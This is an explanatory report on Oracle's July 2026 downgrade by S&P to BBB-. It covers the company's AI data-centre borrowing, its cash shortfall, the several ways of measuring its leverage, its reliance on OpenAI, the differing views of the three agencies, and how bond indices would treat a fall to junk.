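# What a fall to junk would mean for Oracle after its 2026 downgrade to BBB-

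## Credit ratings and Oracle's downgrade to BBB-

Oracle is an American technology company that became known for its database software. It now also rents out computing power from a growing network of data centres, much of it to developers of artificial intelligence, and it has borrowed heavily to build that network. On July 9, 2026, S&P Global Ratings, one of the three large credit rating agencies, lowered its rating of Oracle from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Anything lower is junk. The distinction matters because many investors work under rules that limit how much junk debt they may hold, and because some of Oracle's loans become more expensive when its rating drops. On November 2, 2026, all three agencies still rated Oracle investment grade.

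### Bonds, yields and spreads

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest (the coupon) on set dates to whoever owns the bond, and repays the face value on a final date, the maturity. In September 2025, for example, Oracle sold $3 billion of bonds that mature in September 2030. Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) gives a coupon of 4.450%, or $44.50 a year on every $1,000 of face value, paid in two instalments. Buyers paid 99.938% of face value.

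A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by purchasing it at the current price and holding it to maturity. Buyers of the 2030 notes paid slightly less than face value, so their yield, about 4.46%, was slightly higher than the coupon. A US Treasury bond of similar maturity yielded 3.714% at the time. The difference of about 0.75 percentage points, called the spread, is the extra return investors wanted for lending to Oracle rather than to the US government. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this spread was about 75 basis points.

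A bond's coupon stays fixed while its price moves. If the 2030 notes had dropped to 95% of face value soon after the sale, a new buyer would have earned about 5.6% a year. Oracle's interest payments on those notes would not have changed, but its next bond would have cost more, because investors would not accept 4.45% on a new Oracle bond when an old one offered 5.6%. A loss of confidence therefore hurts existing bondholders immediately but affects Oracle mainly when it borrows again, except on debts whose terms refer directly to its rating.

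Oracle has kept borrowing, and on November 2, 2026 it offered $10 billion of bonds in six parts, with maturities from two to 20 years. The opening guidance on the longest was a spread of about 360 basis points, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界, in *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the 75 basis points of September 2025, because longer bonds usually carry wider spreads, but maturity alone would rarely explain so large a difference.

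### The rating scales and the junk line

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. Utility regulators, as well as bond investors, can care about a borrower's credit standing. Milwaukee NNS, a local news service, covered Oracle's downgrade because the company had sued Wisconsin's utility regulator a few weeks earlier over new credit requirements for data centre operators.

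S&P and Fitch use the same letter grades, and Moody's uses its own. Each step on a scale is called a notch. S&P's highest grade is AAA, and BBB- is the tenth from the top. The scales match up around the junk line as follows.

| Category | S&P and Fitch | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | A- | A3 |
| Investment grade | BBB+ | Baa1 |
| Investment grade | BBB | Baa2 |
| Investment grade (last rung) | BBB- | Baa3 |
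| Junk (first rung) | BB+ | Ba1 |
| Junk | BB | Ba2 |
| Junk | BB- | Ba3 |

"Junk", "high yield" and "speculative grade" mean the same thing, though bankers and fund managers prefer the last two. A borrower that loses its investment-grade rating is called a fallen angel, as are its bonds. A company has a split rating when one agency rates it junk and another rates it investment grade. Whether an investor must then treat the company's bonds as junk depends on the rules of each index and fund.

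An agency also attaches an outlook to a rating to show where the rating may move over the next year or two. A negative outlook is a warning that a cut is possible. A stable outlook means the agency expects no change, but it doesn't necessarily mean the borrower's finances are comfortable.

### S&P's decision of July 9

S&P had warned of a possible downgrade a year earlier, in July 2025, when it moved Oracle's outlook to negative because of the pace of the data centre programme. At the time, S&P expected Oracle's capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) to reach nearly $27 billion in fiscal 2026 (the year to May 31, 2026), but Oracle spent $55.7 billion.

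S&P admitted in the July 2026 report that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business", according to the trade publication PPC Land. It cut Oracle's long-term rating by one notch, to BBB-. It also lowered the short-term rating, which covers debts such as commercial paper (unsecured borrowing for a few months), from A-2 to A-3. The outlook on both became stable.

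S&P bases that outlook on a forecast that Oracle's debt and cash flow will stay stretched for two years, then improve as new data centres open and customers start paying for them. The outlook also reflects S&P's belief that Oracle is firmly committed to keeping its investment-grade rating. S&P cited $5 billion of preferred stock that Oracle issued in February 2026, which converts into ordinary shares, and a plan to sell another $20 billion of equity during the year. Selling shares raises money without adding to debt, but it shrinks existing shareholders' stakes. S&P expects Oracle to sell more shares after 2026 if its finances weaken enough to endanger the rating.

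Oracle's shares rose 2.7% on the day of the downgrade, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). Investors may have learned little from the downgrade, because most of the worrying numbers had been public since Oracle published its annual results in June. But by August 4 the share price had halved since June, to $129, according to Ranganathan's Reuters article *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*.

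### The cash shortfall

S&P's case starts with free cash flow, the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital expenditure. A company with negative free cash flow must borrow, sell shares or run down its savings to cover the gap. Oracle's existing business did well in fiscal 2026, with operations bringing in $32 billion, 54% more than the year before, but its construction programme grew faster. Capital expenditure reached $55.7 billion, which left free cash flow of -$23.7 billion, according to figures on the bond-data site Cbonds.

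S&P had expected Oracle's capital expenditure to be $60 billion in fiscal 2027. Oracle then told investors to expect between $90 billion and $95 billion, and S&P attributed most of the increase to more expensive components and new contracts. New contracts should eventually bring in revenue, but higher component prices only make existing contracts less profitable, unless Oracle can pass the cost on. S&P raised its forecast for the year's cash deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion.

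Oracle expects customers to repay up to $25 billion of its fiscal 2027 spending, which would reduce its net outlay to about $70 billion. S&P's deficit figure already allows for such prepayments. The Next Web reported in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026) that, according to Oracle, prepaid and customer-supplied hardware for its large AI contracts had reached $75 billion. S&P counted this in Oracle's favour. When a customer pays for the chips up front, Oracle borrows less and loses less if the customer later leaves.

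S&P expects the deficit to narrow to about $25 billion in fiscal 2028, according to the bond-trading platform BondbloX, and free cash flow to turn positive by fiscal 2029. The shortfalls for fiscal 2026 through 2028 total roughly $91 billion, which Oracle has to raise from outside or draw from its reserves. The recovery is the hardest part of the forecast to check, because S&P described the unit economics of the AI business as opaque, meaning outsiders cannot readily tell how much profit a data centre leaves once Oracle has paid for chips, power and rent.

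S&P forecast that Oracle's leverage, meaning debt divided by earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), would be about 4.5 in fiscal 2027, above the limit of 4 it had set for a BBB rating. But its previous forecast was higher, at 4.8, and the share sales had since improved it, so a worsening leverage forecast cannot explain why S&P cut the rating in July. The new factors were the size of the cash deficit and S&P's lower opinion of the business.

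Published leverage figures for Oracle vary. Ranganathan used Oracle's reported numbers to put its $129.5 billion of debt at about 4.3 times EBITDA, while S&P analyst Andrew Chang put the ratio at 3.6 in May. Each agency adjusts debt and earnings differently, above all for leases, and Oracle has signed about $260 billion of data centre leases that have yet to begin. One agency's ratio is therefore of little use for judging whether Oracle has crossed another's limit.

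### A different kind of company, and one very large customer

Oracle earned its old rating by selling software to companies and governments, which rarely switch suppliers and pay year after year. That business needs little capital. Cloud infrastructure, the business of renting out computing power, needs a great deal of capital at the start and brings in returns over the life of multi-year contracts. It made up 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60% by fiscal 2028. That shift would make Oracle a riskier borrower even if its cash flow were in balance, because more of its income would come from the less dependable business.

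Oracle also expects much of its income to come from one customer. At the time of the downgrade, it reported $638 billion in remaining performance obligations (RPO), the value of signed contracts not yet recognised as revenue. S&P estimated that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accounted for about half of this, or some $320 billion. OpenAI will owe the money only gradually, as Oracle supplies computing power, and Oracle will collect it only if OpenAI can pay at the time.

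S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk" for Oracle (The Decoder, *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*, 2026). According to S&P, OpenAI's ability to honour its contracts depends on its models staying among the market leaders and on investors continuing to finance it. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still have to pay for the data centres it had leased to serve OpenAI. Oracle might be unable to leave those leases, or might have to find new tenants on worse terms. S&P now tracks OpenAI's commitments to other data centre operators and to chip makers as an indirect measure of the company's prospects.

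In July, S&P took the growth of Oracle's RPO as a sign of strong demand, especially because customers kept signing after Oracle began to ask for prepayment. Its doubts are about the years when contracts come up for renewal. By then, AI developers may have trouble raising money, or they may have stopped selling their services below cost, which would reduce use. Corporate customers may also have found that AI earns them less than they hoped.

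RPO has continued to rise, reaching about $664 billion by early November, $209 billion more than a year earlier. This is mixed news for creditors, because each new contract adds future revenue but most also commit Oracle to more construction before that revenue arrives.

### How Oracle compares with its rivals

Oracle competes with far stronger borrowers. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) listed Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+ and Amazon at AA in July, which are nine, eight and seven notches above Oracle on S&P's scale. Ranganathan put the ratio of debt to EBITDA below 1 for these three companies and for Meta, the fourth large rival.

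Alphabet could pay for years of heavy construction out of a search business with little debt, while Oracle already owed several times its annual earnings when it began building on a similar scale. That difference explains the gap between their ratings. Negative cash flow alone does not explain it, because in August S&P forecast negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 across the six largest hyperscalers, the companies that build data centres on the greatest scale. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) named the six as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

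S&P also expects Oracle to suffer more than its rivals in a downturn. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can fill spare data centres with their own work, while Oracle depends more on outside customers. Its rivals could also afford to keep spending while Oracle cut back. New competitors are entering the rental market: SpaceX has leased computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and S&P thought Meta might follow. More capacity for rent would weaken Oracle's bargaining position whenever it had to find a new tenant.

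Some critics think S&P was too generous. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, accepted that agencies may give companies time to prove a business model, but insisted that the figures must also make sense. The objection has some force, because Oracle's present ratios do little to support the grade, which depends on cash flow three years away and on management's willingness to sell shares. Oracle's plan in November to sell $10 billion of stock alongside its $10 billion of bonds has since given S&P some support on the second point.

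### What the three agencies said in November

The November financing led Moody's and Fitch to review Oracle on the same day, November 2, and they interpreted much the same facts differently. Moody's affirmed its Baa2 rating and kept the outlook negative, as the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网 reported in *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). Moody's estimated that Oracle's AI infrastructure could cost more than $500 billion, including chips and leased buildings. By its figures, Oracle's free cash flow was -$35 billion in the year to August 31, 2026. Moody's normally deducts dividends as well as capital expenditure, so its figure will be lower than Oracle's own. It attributed the negative outlook to the scale of the spending, uncertainty over how Oracle would finance it, and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI.

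*Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* dates from the summer of 2025, and by November 2026 Moody's had still not cut the rating. Oracle disputes the agency's concern about financing. It said on November 23 that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract, but this does not change its reliance on OpenAI, which also concerned Moody's.

Fitch was less worried than S&P and Moody's, affirming Oracle at BBB with a stable outlook and judging that it had enough financial flexibility, according to 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). Oracle held more than $37 billion in cash and marketable securities, and the new bonds and shares would add $20 billion. Its debts fall due over a period stretching to 2066, with only about $10 billion maturing in fiscal 2028. Fitch expects revenue of more than $180 billion and clearly positive free cash flow in fiscal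 2029, and much lower capital expenditure in fiscal 2029 and 2030. With that much cash and so few early repayments, Oracle is unlikely to run out of money soon. But the revenue may not arrive on schedule, and Fitch's forecast relies on the same signed contracts that worry S&P and Moody's.

The prospectus for the November bonds listed expected ratings of Baa2 from Moody's, BBB- from S&P and BBB from Fitch. S&P was the only one of the three with Oracle at the lowest investment-grade rating. Moody's and Fitch would each have to cut their ratings by two notches to lower Oracle to junk.

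**Oracle's credit ratings on November 2, 2026**

| Agency | Long-term rating | Outlook | Latest action | Notches to junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | Stable (as set on July 9) | Cut from BBB on July 9, 2026; expected rating of BBB- on the new bonds, November 2 | 1 |
| Moody's | Baa2 | Negative | Affirmed November 2, 2026 | 2 |
| Fitch | BBB | Stable | Affirmed November 2, 2026 | 2 |

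## How close another downgrade is

Oracle still had its investment-grade ratings on November 28, 2026, but credit traders were already treating it as junk, according to *Credit Markets Brand Oracle And SpaceX As Junk Despite Investment-Grade Ratings* (Scott, 2026). Whether the ratings will follow the market depends partly on downgrade triggers, which are conditions that the agencies publish in advance. A committee decides each rating, and it can downgrade a company before it meets a trigger or wait after it does.

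### The published conditions

According to PPC Land, S&P said in July that it could cut Oracle to junk if it expects leverage to stay above 4.5, if it no longer thinks free cash flow will turn positive by fiscal 2029, or if it loses confidence in the AI industry or in Oracle's plans for it. The last condition has no numerical threshold, so S&P could act on it without waiting for Oracle's results.

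In August, S&P analyst Andrew Chang told Ranganathan that he expected leverage to rise from 3.6 in May to a peak of 4.4 within two fiscal years. If S&P's debt forecast is right, EBITDA only 2.2% below its forecast would push the ratio to the 4.5 limit. S&P's recent errors have been far larger. In July 2025, it expected Oracle to generate about $1 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2026, and the result was -$23.7 billion. Oracle's main protection is that S&P can overlook a brief rise above the limit if it expects the ratio to fall again.

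Koharki describes the cash flow condition differently, as a failure to generate positive free cash flow in 2028. That can't be the fiscal year ending in May 2028, because S&P forecasts a deficit of about $25 billion for that year. The two versions agree if Koharki labels each fiscal year by the calendar year it begins in.

Fitch's limits are lower. In February 2026 it said that leverage persistently above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included, would lead to negative action. Oracle had little room here too, since *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025) forecast a ratio close to 3.5 for fiscal 2026, followed by a meaningful decline. Oracle's reported debt has since passed four times EBITDA, yet in November Fitch affirmed its rating with a stable outlook. Either Fitch's own measure is lower or it considers the excess temporary.

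Moody's has raised its forecasts for Oracle's leverage without cutting the rating. In September 2025 it expected leverage to reach 4x before earnings began to grow faster than debt, according to the Cyprus Mail (2025). By February 2026 it thought the ratio "could approach 5x temporarily". In November it put adjusted leverage above 4x but affirmed the rating. 东方财富网's account of that decision mentions no leverage limit. Moody's has evidently been willing to accept a high peak in leverage, so a change in Oracle's financing or in OpenAI's prospects may matter more to it than a small rise in the ratio.

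| Agency | Conditions or concerns | Latest leverage figure reported | Rating after a one-notch cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | Leverage sustained above 4.5; no path to positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029; negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or the industry | Peak of 4.4 (forecast, August 2026) | BB+ (junk) |
| Moody's | Scale of spending, uncertain financing, dependence on OpenAI | Above 4 (November 2026) | Baa3 (investment grade) |
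| Fitch | Leverage sustained above 3.5, or above 4 with rents (February 2026) | Close to 3.5 in fiscal 2026 (forecast, October 2025) | BBB- (investment grade) |

### Whether S&P loosened its limit

In *AI Patient Zero*, Dubitsky (2026) accuses S&P of relaxing its standards before the July downgrade and writes that the agency acknowledged it had "loosened" its trigger. The numbers support this, since S&P's limit for keeping Oracle at BBB rose from 3.5 in July 2025 to 4 by July 2026.

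S&P probably delayed the downgrade by raising its leverage limit for Oracle. Its measure of Oracle's leverage was 3.6 in May 2026, which was above the old limit but below the new one. The higher limit is hard to justify by Oracle's business, which was becoming riskier at the time, because a riskier business normally has to carry less debt to keep the same rating. A better defence is that Oracle had signed contracts for an unusually large amount of future revenue, so S&P could expect the extra leverage to be temporary.

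The present limit of 4.5 applies to a lower rating, so it isn't a further loosening. S&P says Oracle would have to bring leverage down towards the mid-3 range to regain BBB, which is roughly the standard S&P used in 2025. But S&P raised an earlier limit as Oracle approached it and could do so again, which makes 4.5 a less reliable guide to when it would act.

### How one company can have several leverage ratios

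Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA in mid-2026, which implies EBITDA of about $30.1 billion.

Some analysts subtract cash from debt because a company could use it to repay lenders. Subtracting the $37 billion Oracle held in November leaves $92.5 billion of debt, or 3.1 times EBITDA. S&P normally deducts surplus cash and then adds other obligations, including leases, which helps explain how it could arrive at 3.6 when the reported figures give 4.3. For Oracle, the treatment of leases matters far more than the treatment of cash.

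A lease is like a loan in that the tenant must make fixed payments for years, whether or not the building earns anything. Accountants put a lease on the balance sheet only when it begins, so the roughly $260 billion of data centre leases that Oracle has signed but not started do not yet count as debt. The payments are spread over many years, and a dollar due in 15 years is a smaller burden than a dollar due today, so analysts discount them to their present value to compare the leases with a loan.

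The leases run for 15 to 19 years. If Oracle pays the $260 billion in equal instalments over 17 years, it will pay about $15.3 billion a year. At a discount rate of 7%, near the low end of yields on Oracle's bonds in August, those payments have a present value of about $149 billion. Adding this to reported debt gives about $279 billion, or 9.3 times EBITDA.

**Oracle's leverage under four treatments, using EBITDA of $30.1 billion**

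| What counts as debt | Amount | Ratio to EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Reported debt minus $37 billion of cash | $92.5 billion | 3.1 |
| Reported debt | $129.5 billion | 4.3 |
| Reported debt plus the present value of future leases | $279 billion | 9.3 |
| Reported debt plus all future lease payments | $389.5 billion | 12.9 |

Dubitsky also calculates a ratio of 9.3, perhaps by a different method, since that article starts from $135 billion of debt and $300 billion of commitments, including equipment purchases. PPC Land reported that S&P also adds the $260 billion of leases to Oracle's debt. S&P cannot be counting the full amount yet, because its ratio would then be far above 3.6. It probably adds each lease when the lease begins, between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029.

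The main weakness of the 9.3 figure is that it compares future obligations with present earnings. Oracle signed the leases to house computing power that customers will pay for, but today's EBITDA includes none of that income. A fairer measure would count the leases and the income from them in the same year.

A rough version of that test is possible for fiscal 2029. If Oracle borrowed enough to cover the deficits S&P forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028, about $67 billion in all, its debt and discounted leases would total about $346 billion. To keep the ratio at 4.5, it would need EBITDA of about $77 billion, more than two and a half times the present figure. Fitch expects revenue of more than $180 billion in fiscal 2029, so Oracle would have to turn about 43% of revenue into EBITDA. It turned about 45% of its $67 billion in revenue into EBITDA in fiscal 2026. The estimate leaves out dividends,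 which would add to debt, and share sales, which would reduce it.

S&P's forecast is therefore arithmetically possible, but it requires revenue to almost triple while margins hardly fall. EBITDA also makes this look easier than it is, because it leaves out depreciation, and a company that rents out AI chips has to replace them every few years. Two companies with the same leverage can be in very different positions if one has to spend heavily to maintain its earnings.

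Leases also limit what Oracle could do in an emergency. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, told Ranganathan that leases reduce a company's initial investment but leave it with data centres it cannot sell or pledge as security for new loans. The problem is spreading. In August, S&P Global Ratings found that leases and guarantees were becoming more important in financing AI infrastructure generally.

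### The case that Oracle is already a junk credit

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, and Rod Dubitsky, who writes a financial newsletter, argue that Oracle no longer deserves an investment-grade rating. Dubitsky says the rating is about six notches too high and should be close to single-B or CCC, which are deep in junk.

Their most basic argument is that debt is growing faster than the business. Using S&P's forecasts for fiscal 2022 through 2028, Koharki finds revenue rising 239%, debt rising 412% and free cash flow falling 32%. However, the same article shows cash flow before investment rising 400% to 450%, about as fast as debt. S&P therefore expects construction to absorb the cash, not Oracle's operations to become less able to support its debt. The rating then depends on whether Oracle can stop spending at this rate and still collect the revenue.

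Koharki also doubts that S&P's forecasts are consistent. S&P expects interest costs to rise 271% while debt rises 412%, which implies that the average interest rate will fall by more than a quarter. A borrower whose finances are deteriorating should expect its rate to rise. Timing may explain part of the gap, since money borrowed late in a year adds fully to year-end debt but incurs only a few months' interest that year. It probably doesn't explain all of it, and if interest costs more than S&P expects, free cash flow will take longer to recover.

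Both critics also doubt the revenue, and their case is stronger here. Dubitsky attributes about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion of RPO to OpenAI, which relies on investors to pay its bills. OpenAI reportedly sought at least $30 billion in its latest funding round but had raised only $11 billion when the round closed on November 6. The round valued the company at $1.25 trillion, so investors still saw value in it, but OpenAI needs cash to pay Oracle. Dubitsky calculates that if customers paid 75% of what they have promised, the AI programme would end up about $172 billion short, which is more than Oracle's entire reported debt.

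S&P accepts much of this argument. It expects OpenAI could provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028. Chang called the mismatch between leases and customer contracts an "absolutely key risk". Oracle's customers sign for up to five years, but its leases last at least three times as long. Even if OpenAI pays everything it owes under its first contract, Oracle will need someone to rent the computing power for another ten years or more.

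Dubitsky objects to Oracle's reported cash flow because it includes customer prepayments, which Dubitsky regards as a form of borrowing. Prepayments made up nearly half of operating cash flow in the quarter to August. They are safer than a bank loan because Oracle won't have to return the money if it delivers the service, but they bring forward cash from later years. A customer who pays for the chips now will presumably pay less over the rest of the contract, and the rating agencies are counting on cash from those years.

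Koharki's most effective evidence is S&P Global Ratings' own call with investors on July 13, in which Chang explained the downgrade. According to Koharki, S&P called Oracle and SpaceX outliers among investment-grade companies and conceded that Oracle's financial ratios are not investment grade today. It described Oracle as a "show me" story with limited visibility and said the AI rental business has "no moat", meaning that little protects it from competitors. S&P also complained that it repeatedly had to catch up with Oracle's spending plans.

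The two sides therefore agree about Oracle's present condition but disagree about how much a rating should depend on the future. S&P is entitled to look beyond this year's ratios, but its heavy reliance on fiscal 2029 results is harder to defend when it admits how little it can foresee about them.

### S&P's reasons for waiting

S&P said on the July call that it kept Oracle at investment grade mainly because it expects the company to be "harvesting cash flow" in the third, fourth and fifth years of its contracts. Once a customer's fees have covered the initial cost of the equipment, most of what remains after power, staff and rent is available to repay debt.

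A contract that starts in fiscal 2027 reaches its third year in fiscal 2029, which fits S&P's forecast for positive free cash flow. But Dubitsky counts only one of five flagship campuses in operation, with about 8% of the planned capacity. A campus that opens in fiscal 2028 would not enter its third year until fiscal 2030. Much of the improvement in fiscal 2029 would therefore have to come from lower construction spending. Fitch expects capital expenditure to drop sharply that year, but Oracle would have to avoid signing many new contracts that require more construction.

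Alex Haissl, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn who recommends selling Oracle's shares, told Ranganathan that investors assume the data centres will open on time and earn the expected profits. Delays would hurt Oracle's rating by postponing income and giving S&P reason to abandon its fiscal 2029 forecast.

S&P's other reason is Oracle's commitment to its rating. Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk had already promised to maintain investment grade, Fortune (2026) reported in March, and the company has repeated the promise since. In mid-November, Dubitsky ridiculed S&P for again citing this commitment as a reason to keep the rating. The promise alone would be weak evidence, but Oracle has backed it by selling shares and convertible preferred stock, at its shareholders' expense.

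Raising $10 billion by selling new shares instead of borrowing it would lower Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA by about 0.33, based on EBITDA of $30.1 billion. That is more than three times the gap between S&P's forecast peak and its limit. Oracle's *Fiscal Year 2026 Form 10-K Annual Report* (2026) lists 2.88 billion shares outstanding in June. At the August price of $129, they were worth about $372 billion, so a $10 billion sale would have increased the share count by less than 3%. Oracle could repeat that several times before heavily diluting its shareholders.

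Oracle would most need this defence after bad news about OpenAI, but such news would probably also lower its share price, so it would have to issue more shares to raise the same sum. Dubitsky adds that Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder and largest shareholder, has pledged to support the merger of Skydance and Warner Bros. If that obligation put pressure on Oracle's share price while the company was selling new shares, the two pressures could reinforce each other.

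Some bondholders share S&P's confidence. David Brown, a portfolio manager at Neuberger Berman, told Ranganathan that Oracle has the most strained balance sheet in its sector but will manage its debts to stay investment grade. Neuberger owns Oracle bonds, so Brown has reason to study the company closely, but also an interest in Oracle keeping its rating.

### One more S&P cut, or junk ratings from two agencies

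Oracle is much more likely to get one junk rating than two, though forecasts of a fall often fail to distinguish between them. One more cut by S&P would give Oracle a split rating, with junk at S&P and investment grade at Moody's and Fitch. A second junk rating would also require a two-notch fall at Moody's or Fitch. Agencies can cut two notches at once after a shock, but they more often cut one notch at a time, months apart.

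Around the start of August, Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, saw a risk that Oracle would have two ratings at the lowest investment-grade level, perhaps by the end of 2026. That would require Moody's or Fitch to cut its rating to that level, as S&P already had. She considered a fall to junk a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one, and thought it would depend on whether Oracle could build the data centres and make money from them.

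Events in the autumn made Tyler's nearer risk less likely to materialise in 2026. After Oracle presented its financing plan on October 28, Moody's and Fitch both affirmed their ratings on November 2. Moody's reported that Oracle expected the new money and its existing cash to fund construction through to fiscal 2029, when the programme should start to pay for itself. 东方财富网 reported that Fitch similarly expected cash and the $20 billion of new funding to cover near-term spending. Moody's kept its negative outlook, however, so it evidently still saw a risk of a downgrade. According to Dubitsky, S&P was also keeping Oracle at investment grade in mid-November.

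S&P could realistically cut Oracle's rating again in the next year or two. The forecast peak in Oracle's debt ratio is almost at the limit for its current rating, S&P has repeatedly underestimated the company's spending, and one of S&P's conditions for a downgrade requires only a change of opinion about AI. But the outlook is stable, and Oracle can sell shares to bring the ratio down. A cut before the end of 2026 would be surprising without a new setback.

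Junk ratings from two agencies look much less likely over the same period. If Oracle's problems developed gradually, through rising costs or late data centres, Moody's would probably lower its rating to Baa3 before lowering it to junk, and Oracle would have time between the two decisions to cut spending or sell more shares. Fitch has not signalled a first downgrade.

Those two events are not independent, though. All three agencies' ratings depend on the same contracts, and OpenAI accounts for a large part of them. If OpenAI could no longer pay, Moody's and Fitch would have nearly the same reasons to cut as S&P, and the extra notch between their ratings and junk might give Oracle little time.

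## When Oracle's bonds would leave the investment-grade indices

One more downgrade by S&P would make Oracle junk on that agency's scale, but its bonds would stay in the main investment-grade indices. The largest index providers combine the ratings of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so one junk rating is rarely enough to remove a bond. Starting from Oracle's ratings in November 2026, the three agencies would have to cut a total of at least three notches before Bloomberg removed the bonds, and probably four before its competitor ICE did.

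### What a bond index is and why funds follow one

A bond index tracks the combined return on all the bonds that meet a set of published rules, which usually cover currency, size, time to maturity and credit rating. The Bloomberg US Corporate Index, one of the most important indices of investment-grade company debt, contained about $7.5 trillion of bonds in autumn 2026, according to Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes*.

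When a bond leaves an index, both index fund managers and active managers have a reason to reconsider holding it. An index fund offers investors the return of an index at low cost, so its manager buys the bonds in the index, or a representative sample of them, without judging whether each company is a good borrower. Active managers choose their own bonds, but their clients usually compare the results with an index, so they take a risk if their portfolios differ greatly from it.

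The value of the bonds leaving an index is a poor guide to how much investors would sell. The two main exchange-traded funds that track the Bloomberg US Corporate Index together had only $3.8 billion, and at Oracle's August weight of 1.3% they would have owned about $49 million of its bonds. Far more money follows the index indirectly, through active managers and broader benchmarks such as the Bloomberg US Aggregate, which also admits only investment-grade debt.

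Most bond indices weight companies by the market value of their bonds, so a company's weight grows when it borrows more. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* (2026) reported that Oracle and four other large technology companies made up 4.85% of the Bloomberg index, up from 2.67% at the end of 2024. *The Fall of Fallen Angels* (Ratkowski, 2021) pointed out that the borrowing that raises a company's weight also makes a downgrade more likely. Index funds therefore tend to own a lot of a company's debt just before it loses investment grade.

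### How the providers combine three ratings

Bloomberg uses the middle of a bond's ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Bloomberg's *Fixed Income Index Methodology* (2023) calls this a "two-out-of-three" rule, because a bond needs investment-grade ratings from at least two agencies to qualify. In one of its examples, a bond is rated Ba1 by Moody's, BBB by S&P and BBB+ by Fitch. Bloomberg discards the highest and lowest ratings and treats the bond as BBB, so it still qualifies despite the junk rating from Moody's.

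When only two agencies rate a bond, Bloomberg uses the lower rating, so Oracle is protected from a single junk rating only while all three agencies rate its bonds. If S&P had Oracle at BB+ and Fitch stopped rating it, Bloomberg would classify the bonds as junk even if Moody's still had them at Baa2. Fitch is very unlikely to stop, since it rated Oracle's new bonds as recently as November.

ICE averages the ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Its index of fallen angels requires a junk rating on that average, according to the index rules, ICE Data Indices' *ICE US Fallen Angel High Yield 10% Constrained Index (H0CF)* (2024). Its main investment-grade index, the ICE BofA US Corporate Index, requires an investment-grade rating on the same average, according to the data site DatasetIQ. Unlike Bloomberg's rule, ICE's takes into account how far into junk a single agency goes, so one very low rating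 can outweigh two that are just above the junk line.

Among the smaller index families, MSCI uses the middle rating, like Bloomberg. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Issued Corporate Bond Index Methodology* is the strictest. It uses the lowest of the three ratings, so a cut by S&P alone would remove Oracle from that index. For the iBoxx family, S&P Dow Jones Indices' *iBoxx USD Corporates Yield Plus Index Methodology* averages the ratings and rounds the result to the nearest letter grade, ignoring notches.

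Because of these differences, a company can be investment grade in one index and junk in another, as the European Central Bank (ECB) noted in *Understanding what happens when "angels fall"* (2020). The ECB counts a company as a fallen angel once any of the three agencies has cut it to junk. By that definition, Oracle would become a fallen angel on the day S&P downgraded it, even though Bloomberg and ICE would still list its bonds as investment grade.

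### Four combinations of ratings

The rules are easiest to compare when ratings are converted to numbers. AAA is 1 and each notch down adds 1, so BBB is 9, BBB- is 10 and BB+ is 11. Moody's ratings convert the same way, so Baa2 is 9. The table assumes that ICE rounds its average to the nearest whole notch, and that S&P is the first agency to cut Oracle to junk.

**Index treatment of Oracle's bonds if S&P cut them to BB+**

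| S&P | The other two agencies | Middle rating (Bloomberg) | Average rating (ICE) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB+ (11) | BBB and BBB (9, 9) | 9, or BBB | 9.67, rounded to 10, or BBB- | Stay in both indices |
| BB+ (11) | BBB- and BBB- (10, 10) | 10, or BBB- | 10.33, rounded to 10, or BBB- | Stay in both indices |
| BB+ (11) | BB+ and BBB- (11, 10) | 11, or BB+ | 10.67, rounded to 11, or BB+ | Leave both indices |
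| BB+ (11) | BB+ and BBB (11, 9) | 11, or BB+ | 10.33, rounded to 10, or BBB- | Leave Bloomberg's, stay in ICE's |

If S&P cut Oracle by one notch and the other agencies did nothing (the top row), Oracle's ICE average would fall to BBB-, but its bonds would remain in both indices, and funds that track either one would have no index-related reason to sell. After the July downgrade, Bloomberg's middle rating stayed at BBB, and ICE's average moved from 9 to 9.33, which also rounds to BBB.

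This result holds however ICE treats fractions, because an average of 9.67 is investment grade with or without rounding. The rounding assumption does matter for the two combinations that average 10.33. If ICE treated any average above 10 as junk, it would remove Oracle's bonds in both cases.

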